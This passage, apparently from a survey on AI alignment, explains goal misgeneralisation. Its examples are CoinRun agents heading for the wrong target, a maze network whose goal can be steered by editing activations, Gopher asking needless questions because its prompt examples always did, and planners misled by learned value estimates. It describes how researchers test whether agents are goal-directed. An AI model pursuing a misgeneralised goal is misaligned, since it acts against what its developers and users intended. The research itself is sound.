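Langosco and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a path came from a goal-directed agent. It compares the path's probability under a mixture of agents that pursue various goals with its probability under a mixture of "devices", which follow fixed rules. On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the wrong goal came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7% for a path with mostly random moves.

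However, the researchers generated these paths with hand-written rules, and the devices could sense only the type of square in front of them. None of the devices was a table listing the right move for every square, which would produce the same path to a fixed destination as a planner. The test therefore distinguishes behaviour that looks purposeful from wandering, but doesn't rule out that an agent has memorised a move for each square. It also requires too much computation for a game like CoinRun.

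In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels in a trained maze network that track the location of the cheese. By editing a single activation, they could influence which goal the agent pursued. So the network keeps information about its target at least partly separate from its way of getting there, which would not be true if it had memorised a route. They describe the network as having several context-dependent goals, rather than a single wrong goal or a single habit.

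*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring only that an agent's behaviour fit a goal. That is enough to describe a past failure, but not to predict what the agent will do when its usual route no longer works, because a planner may find another way to the wrong goal, while an agent acting from habit will probably stop making progress.

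### Goals given as input

The CoinRun agent had to learn its goal from rewards, and that goal is now fixed in its weights. Other agents receive a goal as input, as SIMA does when a user tells it to find a red house. If the agent is told during training to get the coin in some episodes and a key in others, all in the same level, running right cannot satisfy both instructions, so the agent benefits from using the instruction.

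An agent that is told its goal can still learn the wrong meaning for the instruction. If every red object in training is a diamond, an agent told to "fetch the red diamond" might later fetch a red cross. It learned what the words refer to from reward, and in training it would have received the same reward whether it took "red diamond" to mean any red object or only a red diamond.

An agent can also learn a requirement that nobody stated. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of simple sums with two unknowns, each showing it asking the user for both values before answering. The prompt told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering, because every example had included one. Its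 weights did not change, so the misgeneralisation came from the examples in the prompt.

It is easier to test whether an agent is acting from habit or pursuing a goal when the goal is given as input. Experimenters can change the instruction without retraining the agent, even in the middle of an episode, and see whether its actions change. An agent that keeps heading for the old target fails the test, much like a rat that keeps pressing the lever.

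Interpreting a language-model agent's choices is harder. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design its environments and the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly. The paper describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for language-model agents. An agent that fails at a task may have the wrong goal, or it may have misread the situation or planned badly.

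A planner given the correct goal can still pursue the wrong one if its search relies on learned value estimates, as KataGo's does. Suppose a planner in CoinRun had the correct reward for the coin but used the critic's values to judge the positions where its search stopped. It would head for the wall whenever the coin was beyond the range of its search.
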